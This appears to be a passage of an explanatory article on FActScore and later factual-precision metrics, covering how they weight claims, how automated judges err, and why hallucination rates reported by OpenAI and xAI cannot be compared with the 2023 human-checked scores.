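Wanner and colleagues' alternative has a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scores only the vital ones. With this scoring, falsifying the key fact in answers to single-answer questions lowered precision from 72.8% to 48.7%. The method helped least with open-ended requests such as biographies, where precision fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. Wanner and colleagues explain that nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation, so the model labelled about 11 of 29 claims vital.

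Measuring recall requires some idea of what a complete answer contains. VeriScore sets a target number of facts, K, and gives full recall to any response with at least K supported facts. The target usually comes from the typical length of the answers being compared, so adding a model that writes long answers changes every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that the untrained model's combined score for precision and recall on biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 when K rose from 5 to 29, even though its answers stayed the same.

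Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead draw up a list of facts from retrieved documents. Iyyer was also one of the researchers behind FActScore. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added together, give the fact its weight, and then

weighted recall = (total weight of the facts that the answer covers) ÷ (total weight of all the facts on the list).

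Suppose the list has three facts, rated 5 and 5, 3 and 3, and 1 and 1. Their weights are 2, 1 and 0. An answer that covers only the first fact has a weighted recall of two thirds but an unweighted recall of one third.

In the unweighted count, six models covered only 3% to 11% of the listed facts about the people from the 2023 study. Their precision was also low, at 6% to 14%, because a claim counted as supported only if the retrieved documents backed it. These figures reflect the retrieval more than the models, so they are not comparable with 58%. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. That holds for biographies, but on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Models also tend to cover the few most important facts better than the full list.

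Min and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They recommend publishing the share of abstentions and the average number of facts alongside the score. For example, the *FActScore* software gave two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, almost the same score, 39.7% and 38.9%. But Alpaca answered every request and averaged about 17 facts per biography, while Vicuna answered 91% of requests and averaged about 46. An Alpaca biography therefore contained roughly 7 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones, compared with 18 and 28 in a Vicuna biography.

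## Can software reproduce the scores, and how do newer models do?

Software ranked the three systems tested in 2023 in the same order as the human fact-checkers, but its scores were off by about four points on average and sometimes by ten. OpenAI and xAI later tested their own models on biography prompts from the study and reported error rates of 1% to 4% for their best models. They counted errors so differently that their rates aren't comparable to the 42% of ChatGPT's facts that the fact-checkers didn't mark as supported in 2023.

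### How the estimator works

The estimator in *FActScore*, which replaces the human fact-checkers, works as follows:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence into atomic facts, and nobody corrects the split.
2. For each fact, a search program picks the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A language model acting as the judge reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?". The fact counts as supported if the judge gives "True" a higher probability than "False". ChatGPT did not reveal its probabilities, so the software looks for either word in its reply.
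4. Optionally, a likelihood test hides each word of the fact in turn, and a different model estimates from Wikipedia text how probable the hidden word is. The fact then counts as supported only if the judge answers "True" and the average probability is high enough.

The likelihood test helps when a judge relies on its assumptions instead of the passages. For example, one biography called the architect Samuel Oboh Nigerian, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. The judge accepted the claim, apparently because of his name, but the likelihood test rejected it.

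Min and colleagues also tried having the software turn each fact into a question and compare the answers, but this worked less well. The model's answer to a question about Oboh's job was "Vice President", which was correct but didn't match "architect", so the software rejected a true fact.

### Is the error really under two points?

The researchers ran the estimator with two judges and compared its scores with the human ones. One judge was ChatGPT, and the other was a version of LLAMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, with extra training in following instructions.

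| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLAMA judge | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLAMA judge with likelihood test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT judge | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT judge with likelihood test | 37.3% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| ChatGPT judge without Wikipedia passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

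*FActScore* reports an estimation error of less than 2%, but only when the best method is chosen for each system, which requires the human scores that the estimator is meant to replace. No single method came within two points for all three systems. LLAMA with the likelihood test missed by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The ChatGPT judge missed by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points respectively. Each missed by about four points on average, and Min and colleagues recommend running both.

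LLAMA with the likelihood test also made PerplexityAI and ChatGPT look nearly equal. It correctly ranked PerplexityAI higher, but by only 2.9 points, when the true gap was 13.2.

Access to Wikipedia mattered a great deal. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it accepted 90.1% of the facts.

A small estimation error doesn't mean that the individual verdicts are right. Random guessing came within 8.3 points of ChatGPT's score, not much worse than the 6.8-point error with ChatGPT as the judge. This can happen because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose a biography has six supported facts and four unsupported ones, so its true score is 60%. A judge that wrongly rejects two supported facts and wrongly accepts two unsupported ones would still give it 60%.

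- Judge A makes two mistakes, accepting two of the unsupported facts. Its score is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%.
- Judge B makes four mistakes, accepting two unsupported facts and rejecting two supported ones. Its score is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

Judge B makes twice as many mistakes as Judge A but gets the score exactly right. The ChatGPT judge resembled Judge A. It was better than LLAMA with the likelihood test at finding unsupported facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts, so it scored the biographies too high. Min and colleagues measured verdicts on single facts with F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the judge flagged. On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT judge had an F1 of 80.2 out of 100, compared with 70.5 for the LLAMA judge.

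Whether mistakes cancel also depends on how accurate the text is. If p is the true share of supported facts, a the share of unsupported facts that the judge wrongly accepts, and b the share of supported facts that it wrongly rejects, then

estimated score − true score = a(1 − p) − bp.

Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of supported facts and 20% of unsupported ones. It will correctly score a text that is 50% supported, because the two kinds of error cancel out. But it will score PerplexityAI's biographies, which are 71.5% supported, almost nine points too low, because it wrongly rejects more facts than it wrongly accepts. This may partly explain why LLAMA with the likelihood test underrated PerplexityAI. The same judge would score a text that is 96% supported 18 points too low, so a judge that was good enough for the models of 2023 may be useless for much more accurate ones.

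Most of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes came from the search step. In 70% of 30 wrong verdicts, the five retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. For example, confirming that an actor did not appear in a film usually requires reading the whole page. In another 17%, the search found the right passage, but irrelevant ones led to the wrong verdict.

The researchers also tried the estimator on ChatGPT's summaries of ten research papers about language technology. It scored the summaries at 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from the researchers' own labels. The error was similar to the errors for biographies, but ten summaries are too few to show that the method works for other kinds of text.

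### Twelve models and human writers

Min and colleagues used the estimator to score 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. They chose 500 new people and compared biographies from 12 models with human-written ones.

The human-written biographies, which averaged 29 facts each, scored higher than those of every model. But the comparison favours the humans because their biographies came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and the estimator checked them against Wikipedia.

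GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was about as precise as ChatGPT but included many more facts per biography (61, compared with 37). It also declined fewer requests (12%, compared with 16%). Based on the ChatGPT judge's scores, a GPT-4 biography contained about 44 supported facts and a ChatGPT biography about 26, an improvement that precision alone mostly misses.

Within a model family, larger models were more precise, but models of similar size varied widely. Among open models with about 7 billion parameters, scores ranged from 17% for StableLM to about 40% for Alpaca and Vicuna.

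The ChatGPT judge's scores and those from LLAMA with the likelihood test had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. That is strong evidence that the estimator can tell good models from bad ones. The correlation is little help in checking the level of the scores, because it would stay the same if one judge scored every model ten points lower. It is also little help in judging how well the estimator ranks models with similar scores. For example, the ChatGPT judge put GPT-4 slightly ahead of ChatGPT, but LLAMA with the likelihood test put it slightly behind.

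### An open-source version

The original estimator depends on commercial models that their owners can change or withdraw. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann replaced them with open models, testing Llama 3.1, Gemma, Qwen and Olmo.

Gemma came closest to the human scores when judging the 2023 biographies. Its scores were 6.3 points too high for InstructGPT, 1.7 too high for ChatGPT and 4.2 too low for PerplexityAI. Its average error of about four points matches that of the original estimator, so two years of progress in open models made the method cheaper to run but no more accurate. Olmo's scores were 11 to 25 points too high, although it split sentences into facts almost as well as Gemma. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma for the judging and Olmo for the splitting, partly because Olmo's training data are public.

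They then rescored ten of the models from the 2023 comparison, using the same biographies:

| Model | ChatGPT judge | LLAMA judge with likelihood test | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 59.9% | 50.1% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 46.3% | 37.1% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 41.7% | 35.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9% | 36.9% | 29.1% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |

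The correlation with both original versions was again over 0.99, but the scores were lower throughout. GPT-4's biographies scored 73%, 60% or 50% depending only on the software. Gemma had been less strict when the facts were split by humans, which suggests that much of the drop came from Olmo's splitting.

### Newer models on the same prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which describes the safety and reliability of the GPT-5 models, tests them on the biography prompts from *FActScore* but scores the responses differently. OpenAI's o3, an earlier model that reasons before answering, lists the distinct claims in each response that are relevant to the prompt. It then checks them in groups of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure.

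OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, two charts from the card, give these claim-level error rates for the biographies:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not given |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | not given |
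| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

The charts name the models only in a legend, but a labelled table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) confirms most of the bars. For models without search, the table lists 2.8% for GPT-5, 3.5% for GPT-5 mini, 7.3% for GPT-5 nano, 23.5% for o3 and 38.7% for o4-mini. The figures for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are inferred from the order of the legend.

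xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used 500 biography questions to test Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the model could search the web but did not reason before answering, and the result is the average share of claims per response with a major or minor error. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the figure as 2.97%, down from 9.89% for Grok 4 Fast. Both companies label these results "FActScore" although they are error rates, so lower is better. In the 2023 sense, a FActScore of 2.97% would mean that almost nothing in the biographies had support.

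### Why the new rates can't be set against 42%

The 42% error rate from 2023 and the 3.7% rate from 2025 can't be compared directly, because the two sets of rules can produce very different figures for the same biography. A hypothetical biography might make 20 claims. Wikipedia confirms 12 and contradicts 2, no evidence exists anywhere for or against 4, and 2 are irrelevant.

Under the 2023 rules, 12 of the 20 claims are supported, so the other 40% count against the score. OpenAI's rules exclude the two irrelevant claims and label the four without evidence "unsure". The error rate is then 11% (2 of 18) if unsure claims stay in the total but don't count as errors, 14% (2 of 14) if they are left out, and 33% (6 of 18) if they count as errors. OpenAI's system card doesn't specify which rule applies.

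Scores also depend on the source, since o3 can search the whole web and not just Wikipedia. They depend on the judge as well, since GPT-4 got three different scores for the same biographies.

Models have very probably become much more accurate since 2023. Zhao and colleagues found errors in only 5.5% to 9.5% of GPT-4o's claims about the same 183 people. The size of the gain is unknown, but the 2023 biographies and their human labels are public, so OpenAI could measure it by running them through o3.

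*It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with synthetic data, reports another version of FActScore. It prompts models with "What do you know about" followed by the subject of a Wikipedia article, which need not be a person. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, splits each answer into facts and checks them against that article. "Inconclusive" facts count against the model being tested.

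A newer model can also score lower than an older one simply because its task is harder. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested models on the conclusions of 185 medical reviews. In its September 2026 results, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, had a factual precision of 44%, compared with ChatGPT's 58% on biographies in 2023.

### Comparisons within one test

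Each chart uses the same prompts, grader and rules for every model, so large differences between models are meaningful. Without search, gpt-5-thinking had less than a sixth of o3's error rate. Search lowered the error rate by 73% to 86% for all five models tested with and without it.

The size of GPT-5's improvement depends on which older model it is compared with. OpenAI highlights that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3, but o3 was unusually unreliable on these prompts. Compared with GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, gpt-5-thinking reduced the error rate by only about a third. The error rate of gpt-5-main, GPT-4o's direct successor, was 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o's. That difference may not mean much, since two OpenAI publications released on the same day differ by 0.9 points on GPT-5 itself. On real ChatGPT conversations with search,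 gpt-5-main did better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates of 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 12.9% for GPT-4o.

A model with a lower error rate also doesn't necessarily know more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that without search, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, while o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly. The two models were much closer here than on biographies, where a model can choose which facts to include, so gpt-5-thinking may have improved its biographies mainly by leaving out doubtful claims. The effect of caution is clearer in the smaller models. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half the questions and answered 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini. Its share of correct answers was also slightly lower, at 22% compared with 24%.

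The number of claims per biography would help settle this, but OpenAI reports claim counts only for real conversations. In those, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so gpt-5-thinking's much lower error rate came with slightly fewer correct claims.

At error rates this low, the grader's own mistakes matter more. If o3 wrongly rejected 2% of true claims, that would account for about half of gpt-5-thinking's 3.7%. OpenAI compared an automated grader with human checkers on real conversations, and they agreed on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to catch real errors the humans had missed. That supports using the grader, but it doesn't establish that the 3.7% is accurate to within a point or two.

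By August 2026, xAI was reporting an internal test of unsupported or invented claims in answers to information-seeking questions. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no FActScore result. On the internal test, Grok 4.6 had a rate of 1.7%, which was worse than the 0.98% for its predecessor Grok 4.5 and the 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but better than the 3.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The 1.7% can't be compared with the 2.97% for Grok 4.1, because the questions were different.
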